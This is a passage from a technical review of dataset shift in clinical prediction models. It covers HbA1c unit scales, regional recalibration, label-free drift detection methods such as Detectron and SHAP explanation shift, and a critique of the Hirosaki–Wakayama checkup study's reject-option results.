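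In a model of diabetes onset, the wrong scale can affect the outcome as well as the inputs. If researchers define diabetes as an HbA1c of at least 6.5% but their data use the JDS scale, they count only people whose NGSP value is about 6.9% or higher. The region then appears to have less diabetes than it does, so a correct model from elsewhere appears to overestimate the risk.

### Differences that remain after conversion

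Laboratories can still give different results after the units are converted. Kashiwagi and colleagues put the measurement error of HbA1c at 2–3%, which is 0.13 to 0.20 percentage points for someone at the diabetes threshold. If this error is random, it largely cancels out in a region's average. A difference in scale shifts every value in the same direction, so averaging over more people doesn't remove it.

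Japanese laboratories check their HbA1c measurements against certified reference samples. In 2011, the institute that supplies these samples passed a comparison with the NGSP's central reference laboratory in Missouri, which led to the official conversion. Other parts of a checkup vary more. The Health and Global Policy Institute reports that equipment, doctors' specialties and systems differ between checkup facilities. It wants more facilities to use the certification or quality-control schemes offered by two Japanese professional societies.

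Facilities may also measure different things. The national checkup can assess blood sugar by fasting glucose or by HbA1c. In Kochi, more than half of the people had no fasting glucose result, so Oyama and Noguchi dropped it from their model. *Temporal Reproducibility of a Genetic Algorithm–Derived Health Risk Score* (Aoki, 2026) reports that some people at a checkup centre in Hokkaido had no HbA1c result because of the programme's rules on who gets the test. A model that needs both tests would have to use an estimated value for one of them for many people.

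Aoki found that leaving HbA1c out of the Hokkaido model barely affected its performance, with a median change in AUROC of at most 0.007. But that model only identified people with an abnormal result on any of the checkup's tests, and most of its inputs were the results of those same tests. Leaving out HbA1c could have a much larger effect on a model that predicts future diabetes.

### When everyone's reading is off by the same amount

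In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) tested how a fixed measurement error changes a model's predictions. Instead of checkup data, they used readings from adults with type 1 diabetes who wore continuous glucose monitors, which are small sensors worn on the body. The model predicts whether a person's glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL within the next hour. Before any shift, it had an AUROC of 0.946 and caught 90% of these episodes at a risk threshold of 50%.

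The researchers took 100,000 points from the test data, shifted every reading up or down by 5 or 20 mg/dL, and recalculated the model's features. They still used the original readings to determine whether an episode had occurred. Shifts of 5 mg/dL had only mild effects. Adding 20 mg/dL did not notably lower AUROC or average precision, which summarises how many alerts are correct across all thresholds, but sensitivity fell significantly, so the model missed more episodes.

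A simple logistic model shows how this can happen. Suppose that

logit(risk) = a − 0.05 × glucose.

Adding 20 mg/dL to every reading lowers everyone's logit by 1, which multiplies their odds by e⁻¹, or 0.37. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But a person whose risk should be 60% now gets 36%. With an alert threshold of 50%, everyone whose risk should be between 50% and 73% loses their alert. If the hospital knows the size of the offset, it can subtract the offset from each reading. Otherwise, it can update the model's intercept.

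The study's model uses decision trees rather than this formula, so an offset could in principle change its ranking. However, one of its two most important features is how fast glucose is changing, and adding 20 to every reading does not change the differences between them. When the researchers instead added 5% random noise to each reading, they changed these differences, and the AUROC fell.

The design may also partly explain why the AUROC did not change. The model makes no prediction for anyone whose reading is below 70. After the upward shift, a person whose true glucose is 60 has a reading of 80 and is included in the test. Such people are probably easy to identify as high-risk, which would help keep the AUROC up.

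An offset leaves the ranking of people unchanged only if it applies to everyone. If half of a region's clinics report HbA1c on the JDS scale and half on the NGSP scale, the offset makes the ranking worse as well as the decisions. A person with a true NGSP value of 6.6% may be recorded as 6.2% on the JDS scale, and so rank below someone recorded as 6.4% on the NGSP scale.

The size of a shift did not reliably indicate how much harm it did. Leung and colleagues measured how far the features had moved from the training data on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The upward shift of 20 scored only 0.020. Data from people whose glucose varied widely scored 0.042, yet the model's sensitivity and average precision were higher for them than for the whole test group.

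### Different risks for people with the same results

Even with perfect measurements, the same checkup results can indicate different risks in different places. SCORE2, a European score published in 2021, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from their age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Its developers divided countries into four groups by their death rates from cardiovascular disease and recalibrated the score for each group. For a 50-year-old man who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg, total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L and HDL cholesterol of 1.3 mmol/L, the score gives 5.9% in a low-risk country such as France and 14.0% in a very high-risk one such as Romania.

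The man's features are the same in both countries, so this is an outcome shift. It reflects everything the score leaves out, probably including diet, poverty and medical care. The developers estimated how common cardiovascular disease is in each group of countries largely from national death statistics, so a country doesn't need its own long follow-up study to use the score. But one correction for a whole group can't account for differences between regions within a country.

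Aomori, where the Iwaki project takes place, has the shortest life expectancy of Japan's 47 prefectures. In 2015 it was 78.7 years for men, compared with 80.8 nationally. *Association of the COVID-19 pandemic with changes in objectively measured sedentary behaviour* attributes this mainly to smoking, obesity and heavy drinking. To the extent that this is right, the shift in Aomori would be mostly a covariate shift for a model that includes all three factors, and an outcome shift for a model without them.

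In Miyagi Prefecture, also in the north, 31.9% of people who attended checkups in the 2023 fiscal year had metabolic syndrome or were close to it, compared with 28.8% nationally. Risk factors were therefore more common among those attending in Miyagi, but the figures again don't show whether a person with given risk factors was more likely to fall ill there.

Medication makes readings from different regions harder to compare. Nationally, 31.1% of the people who attended checkups in 2024 were taking medication for high blood pressure, diabetes or abnormal blood fats. A blood pressure of 125 on medication does not necessarily carry the same risk as 125 without it. If doctors in one region prescribe earlier, its residents will have better readings, and a model that ignores medication may treat those taking it as if they had never had the condition.

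### Testing a checkup model in another country

Researchers have begun to train models on checkups in one country and test them in another. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for Incident Hypertension Based on Regular Health Checkup Data* used a cohort of 973,303 South Koreans, with checkups from 2002 to 2013, to build a model that predicts high blood pressure within five years. The study represented each eligible person by their first checkup and externally validated the model on JMDC, a Japanese database of 12.1 million people.

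People in the Korean cohort counted as having high blood pressure only if they had received the diagnosis at least twice and were taking medication for it. Someone with a blood pressure of 160 who never sees a doctor would therefore not count. Such cases could be common. The Health and Global Policy Institute cites Japanese research in which 66% of people with high-risk checkup results did not visit a doctor within a year. If Koreans and Japanese with the same results differ in how readily they seek treatment, a model can give the wrong risk of a recorded diagnosis even if the disease develops in the same way.

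JMDC gets its records from employers' health insurance societies, whose members attend checkups at more than twice the rate of people with municipal insurance. Good performance on JMDC data would therefore be stronger evidence that the model works for employees and their families than that it works for retired people in a rural town.

*Machine Learning Prediction Model for Dyslipidemia and Its Association With Atherothrombotic Events* used the same Korean cohort to predict dyslipidaemia, or abnormal blood fats, within five years. It tested the model on JMDC and on UK Biobank, whose participants are volunteers, and also examined whether people with higher predicted risks later had more heart attacks and strokes. People rarely leave a heart attack untreated, so this last test depends less on how readily people in each region seek care. But it mainly shows whether the model ranks people correctly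 by risk, not whether the predicted risks are accurate.

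## How can one tell, before outcomes are known, whether a shift affects predictions?

A region that adopts a model predicting the five-year risk of high blood pressure has to wait five years to learn whether the predictions were right. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* (2025) points out that following patients for that long is laborious and expensive, and that some may need tests outside their ordinary care. Researchers monitoring clinical AI most often report the AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, according to the review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*. All of these require outcomes, and until those arrive, a hospital has only its patients' features and the model's predictions.

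### Inputs, outputs, errors and decisions

A difference between two sites can appear in the model's inputs, its outputs, its errors, or the decisions that staff base on it. A difference in one of these does not always produce a difference in the next. The fever model, for example, predicts a 30% risk of sepsis for patients with a fever and 5% for everyone else. Suppose each hospital raises an alert at a predicted risk of 20%.

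| | Source | Hospital B | Hospital D | Hospital E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| True risk with fever | 30% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| True risk without fever | 5% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Patients who get an alert | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Patients whose true risk is at least 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

At hospital B, the inputs and outputs change and the number of alerts doubles, but every prediction is correct and every alert is justified. At hospital D, the inputs and outputs match the source exactly, yet every prediction is too low. The alerts still go to the right patients, because the true risks of 40% and 8% fall on the same sides of the threshold as the predicted 30% and 5%. With a threshold of 35%, the same errors would mean that nobody with a fever got an alert, despite a true risk of 40%. At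 hospital E, a fifth of patients get an alert, but none of them should, because a treatment halves the risk for patients with a fever and brings it below the hospital's threshold.

Inputs can also change without affecting the outputs. If one hospital's patients are taller, the fever model's predictions stay the same because it doesn't use height.

### Comparing the inputs

The simplest check compares the features one at a time, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a feature such as systolic blood pressure, let F(x) be the share of people at a site with a reading of x or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two sites:

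D = max |F_source(x) − F_target(x)|, over all values of x.

If 60% of people at one site and 50% at the other have a reading of 130 or lower, and no other reading gives a wider gap, D is 0.10. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution.

With 100 people from each site, the gap has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. If blood pressure is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, that is a difference of about 7 mmHg between the averages. With 10,000 people from each site, a gap of 0.019 is enough, or about 0.7 mmHg, which would hardly change anyone's predicted risk. Health datasets are often larger than that, so we should expect a long list of significant differences between two hospitals, like the one Tranchellini and colleagues found in intensive care, even when the model works well at both.

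A hospital that tests 34 features at the 5% level should also expect one or two false alarms even if the two sites are identical. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so a feature is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/34, or about 0.0015.

*AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, used this procedure on 34 features to tell one hospital's patients from another's. The researchers drew batches of patients from each hospital and calculated a drift score for every batch. The score separated the two hospitals with an AUROC of 0.82 when batches had 25 patients, and perfectly when they had 100 or more. At the researchers' threshold for minor drift, there were no false alarms, and with at least 500 patients the score flagged every batch from the other hospital. The difference between the hospitals stayed the same throughout,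 so the improvement came entirely from the larger batches. These results show that the score can detect that patients come from another hospital, which is much easier than identifying a hospital where the model fails.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features combine. Two hospitals might have the same overall distributions of age and blood pressure, but the oldest patients might have the highest pressures at only one of them. A classifier two-sample test can detect this difference. Researchers train a site classifier, like the one for importance weights, on half of the records and count how many of the other half it classifies correctly. Coin tosses would classify at least 60 of 100 records correctly about 3% of the time, so 60 correct classifications are evidence that the hospitals differ.

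Here too, large samples make trivial differences significant. Coin flips would classify at least 5,100 of 10,000 records correctly only about 2% of the time, so a classifier that is right for 51% of them would give a significant result though it is almost useless. The classifier's accuracy or AUROC is more informative than its p-value because it doesn't automatically grow with the number of test records. But even a classifier that separates the sites perfectly may do so using postcodes or the name of a laboratory.

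*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) studied X-rays from the period when COVID-19 appeared and found that a model's performance was a poor indicator of whether its inputs had changed.

### Comparing the outputs

A hospital can compare the model's predictions instead of its input features, so that changes in features the model doesn't use don't affect the result. Black box shift detection does this by applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the predicted probabilities at the two sites, without needing access to the model's inner workings. But it would detect a shift at hospital B, where nothing is wrong, and miss the problems at hospitals D and E.

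*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes CheXstray, a monitoring system that combines information about how an image was taken, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed version of the image into a single drift measure. This measure tracks more kinds of change than any one of these inputs would, but when it rises, staff still have to find out whether the predictions changed or only the images did.

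### Detectron: whether good models disagree about the new patients

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron to detect only the shifts that threaten a model's accuracy. It relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. In the melanoma example, a model based on the mole's appearance and one based on ink mostly agree if dermatologists mark nearly every melanoma. They disagree at a clinic where nobody draws on the skin, and the training data can't be used to tell which one is right.

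The definition of harm follows from this. Take a class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design, and a maximum acceptable error α on source patients. A covariate shift is harmful if the class contains two or more models that each have an error of at most α at the source, and

P(the models disagree about a target patient) > P(the models disagree about a source patient).

The paper's formula reverses the condition on α, but its text makes the intended condition clear. The definition doesn't refer to the true outcomes, so it doesn't quite describe harm in the ordinary sense. When the models disagree, the deployed model may be right about the new patients. Every model in the class may also agree and be wrong, as in the surgical example, where any straight line that fits the source well underestimates the risk of 80-year-olds. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test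 can fail when the class of models is too simple.

To run the test, a hospital needs the labelled source data, some source records that the developers never used, and a small sample of unlabelled records from the new site. For a yes-or-no outcome, the steps are as follows:

1. Start from the deployed classifier, and use it to classify each new record.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to predict the correct outcomes for the source records but to contradict the deployed classifier on the new ones.
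3. Stop if its performance on held-back source records drops by more than 5%.
4. Set aside the new records on which it disagreed, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Train up to five in this way.
5. Calculate the disagreement rate, the share of new records on which at least one of these classifiers contradicted the deployed one.
6. Repeat the procedure 100 times with unused source records in place of the new ones. The test reports a shift if the rate for the new site is higher than in 95% of these runs.

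In step 2, each new record has a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new records. With 20 new records, contradicting the deployed classifier on all of them earns a reward of 20/21, less than the reward of 1 for classifying one more source record correctly. So the classifier being trained learns to disagree only where doing so barely reduces its accuracy on source records.

The comparison in step 6 is essential because a flexible classifier can also learn to disagree about familiar patients by memorising them. Suppose that with 20 source records, the disagreement rate is 40% or less in 95 of the 100 runs. A rate of 65% at the new hospital would then be a warning, but 35% would not. If training goes on too long, the rate reaches 100% for both sites and the test can't detect a shift.

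Ginsberg and colleagues proved that a higher disagreement rate implies covariate shift when the rate comes from records that the classifiers did not train on. In practice, they use the whole sample for both training and measuring disagreement, because splitting a sample of 20 would leave too few records for each. They rely instead on the comparison with the source to limit false alarms to 5%.

A second version of the test measures uncertainty. It averages the probabilities from the deployed classifier and the disagreeing ones, then calculates the entropy of the average for each patient:

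−Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes.

For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy is highest when the average probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the entropies at the two sites.

Two of the three datasets in the paper are medical. In the first, a model was trained to diagnose heart disease from nine features of patients in Cleveland and Hungary. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 when it was applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. In the second, a neural network was used to detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Its accuracy was 93% at the three hospitals that supplied the training images and 81% at another, whose equipment produced images with higher contrast. The table shows how often each test detected the shift in 100 random samples, with the false alarm rate held at 5%.

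| | Heart disease: 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients | Tissue: 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Site classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Detectron is clearly better with very small samples, which would help a hospital that wants a warning within days of installing a model. On the heart data, however, the ordinary site classifier was nearly as good with 50 patients, and many hospitals could collect that many records in a day.

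All three shifts in the paper made the models worse, so the experiments show that Detectron detects harmful shifts, but not that it ignores harmless ones. A hospital would want to know both. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only when there is no shift at all. False alarms can harm patients. Ginsberg and colleagues note that if the test clears a model for some hospitals but not others, patients at the rejected hospitals may receive worse care.

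*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses this gap. It also uses disagreement between models, but separately requires robustness to shifts that don't make the model worse. The goal is a quantity that can be computed without outcomes and that changes if and only if the model deteriorates. No such quantity can exist in general, because the inputs and outputs at hospitals D and E are the same as the source's. Any guarantee of this kind therefore has to assume something about P(Y|X).

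### SHAP values and explanation shift

One can also compare how the model arrives at its predictions at each site. SHAP values divide a prediction among the features, using a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a stroke from smoking and high blood pressure. Half of people smoke, half have high blood pressure, and the two are independent. The model predicts 4% for people with neither, 8% for those who only smoke, 12% for those with only high blood pressure, and 24% for those with both. The average prediction is 12%. For someone with both, the rule asks how much the expected prediction rises as we learn each fact, and averages over the two orders in which we could learn them:

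| Order | Rise from smoking | Rise from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 12% → 16%: 4 points | 16% → 24%: 8 points |
| Blood pressure first | 18% → 24%: 6 points | 12% → 18%: 6 points |
| SHAP value (average) | 5 points | 7 points |

The 16% is the average prediction for smokers, and the 18% is the average for people with high blood pressure. The two SHAP values add up to 12 points, the difference between this person's prediction of 24% and the average of 12%. SHAP values always add up to this difference, a property mathematicians call efficiency. A feature that never changes the prediction gets a value of zero.

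To compare sites, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, calculate SHAP values for held-back source records and for new records, then train a classifier to guess from these values alone which group a record belongs to. If the classifier's AUROC is about 0.5, the features contribute to the predictions in the same way in both groups. If it is higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which features' contributions have changed. The researchers who compared Hirosaki and Wakayama instead used SHAP values to cluster individual Wakayama records.

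Three simulations by Mougan and colleagues, to which Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, returns in more detail, show how this method differs from the others:

| What changes | Inputs, one at a time | Outputs | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation between two features the model multiplies | No change | Change | Change |
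| A feature the model does not use | Change | No change | No change |
| Two features swap distributions, and the model adds them | Change | No change | Change |

In the first simulation, the outcome depends on the product of two features, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. Even with 50,000 records from each group, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate features found no significant difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But a flexible site classifier that used both features together could also have detected the change, and so could a test of the model's outputs, because the average product rises from 0 to 0.2.

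Mougan and colleagues say that SHAP values also reveal a new correlation when the model is a simple weighted sum. This holds in their derivation because it recalculates the values with the new site's correlations. If the calculation uses the source's averages throughout, each SHAP value is the feature's distance from its average times a constant, so its distribution changes only if the feature's does.

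The example with swapped features is the strongest argument for comparing SHAP values rather than outputs. At the source, one feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and in the new data these ranges are swapped. The model adds the two features, so the distribution of its outputs stays the same while the SHAP values of each feature change. Similarly, a clinical risk score could get most of its points from age at one hospital and from blood pressure at another, and the total scores could match even though the patients are quite different.

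SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of outputs also changes the distribution of SHAP values. But the original detector uses a linear classifier, which can miss a change in spread that leaves the averages unchanged. An explanation shift, like an output shift, may also be harmless. If the age-and-blood-pressure score gives everyone the right risk, it works at both hospitals even if its SHAP values are distributed differently there.

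### What no test can detect without outcomes

SHAP values, predictions, disagreement rates and out-of-distribution scores for individual records are all calculated from the features and the model. If two sites have the same P(X), these quantities have the same distribution at both, even if P(Y|X) differs. A test based on them with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm 5% of the time at hospital D, as often as if nothing had changed, no matter how many records it uses.

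Mougan Navarro shows that SHAP values can differ when only P(Y|X) changes, but only by training a second model on outcomes from the new site and comparing its SHAP values with those of the original model. A hospital that has those outcomes can test the original model on them directly.

Even when the inputs do change, they don't reveal whether P(Y|X) changed with them. At hospital C in the original fever example, 22.2% of patients have a fever, compared with 20% at the source. If this is a covariate shift, the model is right and we should expect sepsis in

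0.222 × 30% + 0.778 × 5% = 10.6% of patients.

If it is a prevalence shift, the frequency of fever is still 60% among patients with sepsis and 15.6% among the others. The prevalence π then has to satisfy

0.60π + 0.156(1 − π) = 0.222,

which gives about 15%, and every prediction is too low. The same records support both conclusions. A hospital can choose between them only by knowing something about the cause, for example that there is an outbreak of an infection that often leads to sepsis.

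Outside knowledge is also a reason to examine features that a model doesn't use. In the earlier smoking example, a model that used only age underestimated the risk of a heart attack at the target. Suppose both sites record smoking, but the model leaves it out. Comparing predictions or SHAP values would show no difference between the sites. Comparing smoking rates would show that half of the target's 60-year-olds smoke, compared with a fifth at the source, and doctors know that smoking raises the risk of a heart attack. Ignoring unused features prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide the best available warning. It would be sensible to monitor known causes of the outcome whether or not the model uses them.

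### Do these measures track performance in real hospitals?

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tested this on 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, from the public database MIMIC-IV. The features were mainly age, sex, ethnic group, and broad categories of diagnoses and procedures. The researchers measured how much the feature distributions differed between each pair of years and used these distances to sort the years into two clusters. They also trained models for each year to predict death in hospital, tested each model on all 12 years, and clustered the years again by how the models performed.

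The two sets of clusters almost coincided. Clustering by features divided the years into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, while clustering by the sensitivity of random forest models divided them into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The match was statistically significant for all six performance measures with random forests. With gradient boosting, it was significant for all six under one clustering method and for five under the other.

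This supports monitoring inputs less strongly than the p-values suggest. In the middle of the period, American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about 68,000 diagnosis codes instead of 13,000. The researchers grouped the codes into broad chapters, but the switch still changed how often each chapter appeared, so the features and the performance both shifted at the same time. The significance test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so the study has in effect one large shift rather than 12 separate observations. It shows that a big change in coding can appear in both inputs and errors, but not that a hospital could use the size of an input shift to predict how far performance will fall.

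The researchers could identify the covariate shift from features alone, but they needed records of who had died to identify changes in P(Y|X).

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues found in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) that the levels can change separately. They built models of sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury for each of two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. They trained each model on earlier years and tested it at the same hospital on later ones, up to 2021, so the study doesn't test what happens when a model moves from one hospital to the other.

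The AUROCs did not change significantly between years for any of the six models. At the community hospital, however, the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models drifted at higher predicted risks, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose for all three conditions. For sepsis, that share rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share of patients who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. At the heart centre, alert rates were stable, and only the sepsis model's calibration changed slightly.

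The researchers suspect that the extra alerts came from fuller records, since the number of observations per patient had grown. They also tested whether calibration was less stable for sepsis and delirium because those conditions are rarer than kidney injury. When they made kidney injury equally rare in the data, the calibration of its predictions stayed stable. They think the difference may come from how the conditions were labelled. Kidney injury was labelled by a fixed clinical rule, and sepsis and delirium by discharge diagnosis codes, which change with coding policy.

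To judge the effect on decisions, they calculated net benefit. With N patients and an alert threshold t, it is

(true alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t).

The last factor is the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a true one. A hospital that alerts at a risk of 50% counts them equally, while one that alerts at 10% accepts nine false alerts for each true one. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years for any model at the thresholds the researchers considered relevant, and they concluded that the models had remained equally useful.

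The choice of threshold largely explains this result. The community hospital's sepsis model raised an alert at a risk of about 2.7%, so one true alert offsets about 36 false ones. The increase in alerts is 5.3 per 100 patients. Even if all of these extra alerts were false, the net benefit would fall by only 5.3/36, or about 0.15 true alerts per 100 patients. A change that small is hard to detect, but nurses would probably notice 45% more sepsis alerts.

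The alert rate was also the only signal here that didn't require outcomes. It would have shown the community hospital that something had changed, but not whether the extra alerts were justified. The AUROC does require outcomes, and it would not have shown the change.

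## What did the Hirosaki and Wakayama checkup data show?

Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues trained prediction models on health checkups from Hirosaki and tested them on checkups from Wakayama, in western Japan (*Out-of-distribution reject option method for dataset shift problem in early disease onset*, *Scientific Reports*, 2025). The models ranked people by risk less accurately in Wakayama than in Hirosaki. When the researchers withheld predictions for the people whose records looked least like Hirosaki's, the AUROC for diabetes rose from 0.80 for everyone to 0.90 for those who remained. They also proposed dividing dataset shifts into those that considerably affect a model's predictions and those that do not.

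### The two datasets

The Hirosaki data come from the Iwaki project's checkups between 2005 and 2020, and the Wakayama data from a research study's checkups in 2018 and 2019. Both cover far more than an ordinary checkup, including diet, sleep, stress and education. The datasets share 383 items. The researchers kept 334, dropping any that lacked two consecutive years of data or were missing from at least half of either dataset.

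| | Hirosaki | Wakayama |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 15,454 | 1,531 |
| Average age | 55.6 | 65.3 |
| Men | 38.7% | 43.9% |
| Average HbA1c | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Average systolic blood pressure | 126.5 mmHg | 129.1 mmHg |
| Taking medication for abnormal blood fats | 11.5% | 25.8% |
| Sleep disturbed by waking at least three times a week | 7.6% | 28.1% |
| Developed diabetes within a year | 258 of 10,359 (2.5%) | 12 of 312 (3.8%) |
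| Developed dyslipidaemia within a year | 1,508 of 4,601 (32.8%) | 22 of 93 (23.7%) |
| Developed high blood pressure within a year | 1,139 of 6,649 (17.1%) | 33 of 179 (18.4%) |

Only about a thousand people attend the Iwaki checkup each year, so many of the Hirosaki records must come from repeat visits. The Wakayama participants were almost ten years older on average. They also ate more bread and less miso soup, ramen and natto (fermented soybeans).

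The last three rows are the most important for judging the study. Wakayama had only two years of checkups, which left few people with a known outcome a year later. The Wakayama test of the diabetes model had 12 cases. Dyslipidaemia had a further problem because its criteria included an LDL cholesterol of 120 mg/dL or more. The median in Wakayama was exactly 120, so at least half of the people there already had the condition.

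### How far the AUROC fell

For each disease, the researchers trained a model with XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. They narrowed the 334 items to 20 by repeatedly removing the least useful ones. The diabetes model's 20 features include HbA1c, blood glucose, triglycerides, kidney function and arterial stiffness, along with less obvious items such as how much chicken and radish a person eats. The model does not use age.

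The AUROC was lower in Wakayama than in Hirosaki by 0.11 for diabetes, 0.09 for dyslipidaemia and 0.02 for high blood pressure. These differences are very uncertain because there were so few cases. For diabetes, by a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 from 12 cases and 300 other people has a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.95, which includes the Hirosaki AUROC of about 0.91. For dyslipidaemia, the interval around 0.70 is about 0.57 to 0.83, which includes the Hirosaki AUROC of about 0.79. Dataset shift may well have made the models worse, but chance alone could produce falls of this size. A change in case mix could also lower the AUROC while leaving every predicted risk correct.

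The Hirosaki figures may be too high as well. They come from cross-validation, and the same residents return year after year. Unless the researchers kept all of a person's records in one fold, some people were in both the training and test data, which would make the model look better than it is.

### Items that Wakayama recorded differently

The preprint's supplement lists the average of every item, and some of the differences between the two sites can't be real differences between people. Average blood calcium, one of the diabetes model's 20 features, is 9.5 in Hirosaki and 4.7 in Wakayama. A level of 4.7 mg/dL would be a medical emergency, but 9.5 mg/dL equals 4.7 milliequivalents per litre, so the sites almost certainly used different units.

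Both sites also passed weak electrical currents through the body to estimate fat and muscle. Every Wakayama reading at 500 kHz is zero, which is impossible for a human body. Presumably the machine in Wakayama did not measure at that frequency, and someone stored the missing readings as zeros. Three of the dyslipidaemia model's 20 features are readings at 500 kHz.

If the models received these values as listed, the affected features were useless for telling people in Wakayama apart. For example, a decision tree that splits people at a calcium level of 9.3 would put everyone there in the low group. The effect on the AUROC may be small, since HbA1c and glucose probably matter far more for diabetes than calcium does. Anyone with the data could easily check by doubling Wakayama's calcium values, retraining the dyslipidaemia model without the three electrical readings, and seeing how much of the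 fall in AUROC remained.

### The reject option and five OOD scores

A reject option lets a system decline to predict. Tosaki and colleagues tested a version that gives each person an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how unlike the training data their record is, and rejects everyone whose score is above a threshold. The rejection rate is the share of people rejected. The researchers compared five scores, all from neural networks trained only on Hirosaki's records.

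| Score | How to calculate it | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Compress a record, rebuild it, and add up the squared differences | The record has an unusual combination of values |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Train five networks from different random starting points, and take the standard deviation of their predicted risks | The networks disagree |
| Ensemble epistemic uncertainty | Take the entropy of the average prediction, and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions | The networks disagree, and each is fairly confident |
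| Energy | −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are one network's raw scores for the two outcomes | Neither outcome has a high raw score |
| GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement) | Fit a bell-shaped distribution to a network's internal values for each outcome, and measure how far a new record is from both | The internal values are far from those of either group |

The epistemic score separates disagreement among the networks from ordinary uncertainty about the outcome. If every network predicts a risk of 50%, the outcome is uncertain but the predictions are the same, so the score is zero. If one network predicts 10% and another 90%, the average is still 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.53 bits.

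The reconstruction error comes from a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The first half turns a person's 334 values into 75 numbers, and the second half uses those numbers to rebuild the original values. Training makes the rebuilt values as accurate as possible, while keeping the 75 numbers close to a standard bell curve so that similar people have similar codes. Because 75 numbers can't hold everything in the record, the network has to exploit the patterns in Hirosaki's data, such as which values tend to rise together. If xⱼ is a person's value for item j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value, the OOD score is

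Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², summed over the 334 items.

Suppose a record has just two items, weight and waist size, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two are nearly always equal in Hirosaki. An autoencoder can then store only the average of the two and use it to rebuild both. For someone at +2 on both items, the average is 2 and both rebuilt values are correct, so the score is 0 even though the person is unusually heavy. Someone at +1.5 for weight and −1.5 for waist size has a rare combination of values, though neither is extreme. The average is 0, so both values are rebuilt as 0 and the score is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

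A hospital can add an autoencoder to an existing prediction model without changing the model. Privacy rules often make it difficult for sites to share data. The autoencoder doesn't require the two sites to share any, whereas importance weighting needs features from both.

But the autoencoder scores all 334 items, and each prediction model uses only 20. A person with unusual eating habits could get a high score and have their diabetes prediction withheld because of foods that the diabetes model ignores. An unusual HbA1c value can have little effect on the score, since a reconstruction error of three standard deviations adds only 9 to the sum of 334 squared errors. A score based on each model's own 20 features would be an obvious comparison.

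### What the rejection curves showed

Researchers draw a rejection curve by lowering the threshold step by step, which rejects the people with the highest scores first, and recalculating the AUROC for those who remain. If the curve rises, the system is rejecting people whom the model ranks badly. Tosaki and colleagues did this until they had rejected 40% of people.

With the autoencoder, the AUROC for diabetes rose from 0.80 to 0.90 at a rejection rate of 31.1% (97 of the 312 people). For dyslipidaemia, it rose from 0.70 to 0.76 at a rejection rate of 34%. For high blood pressure, it barely changed, as expected, since that model had hardly got worse in Wakayama.

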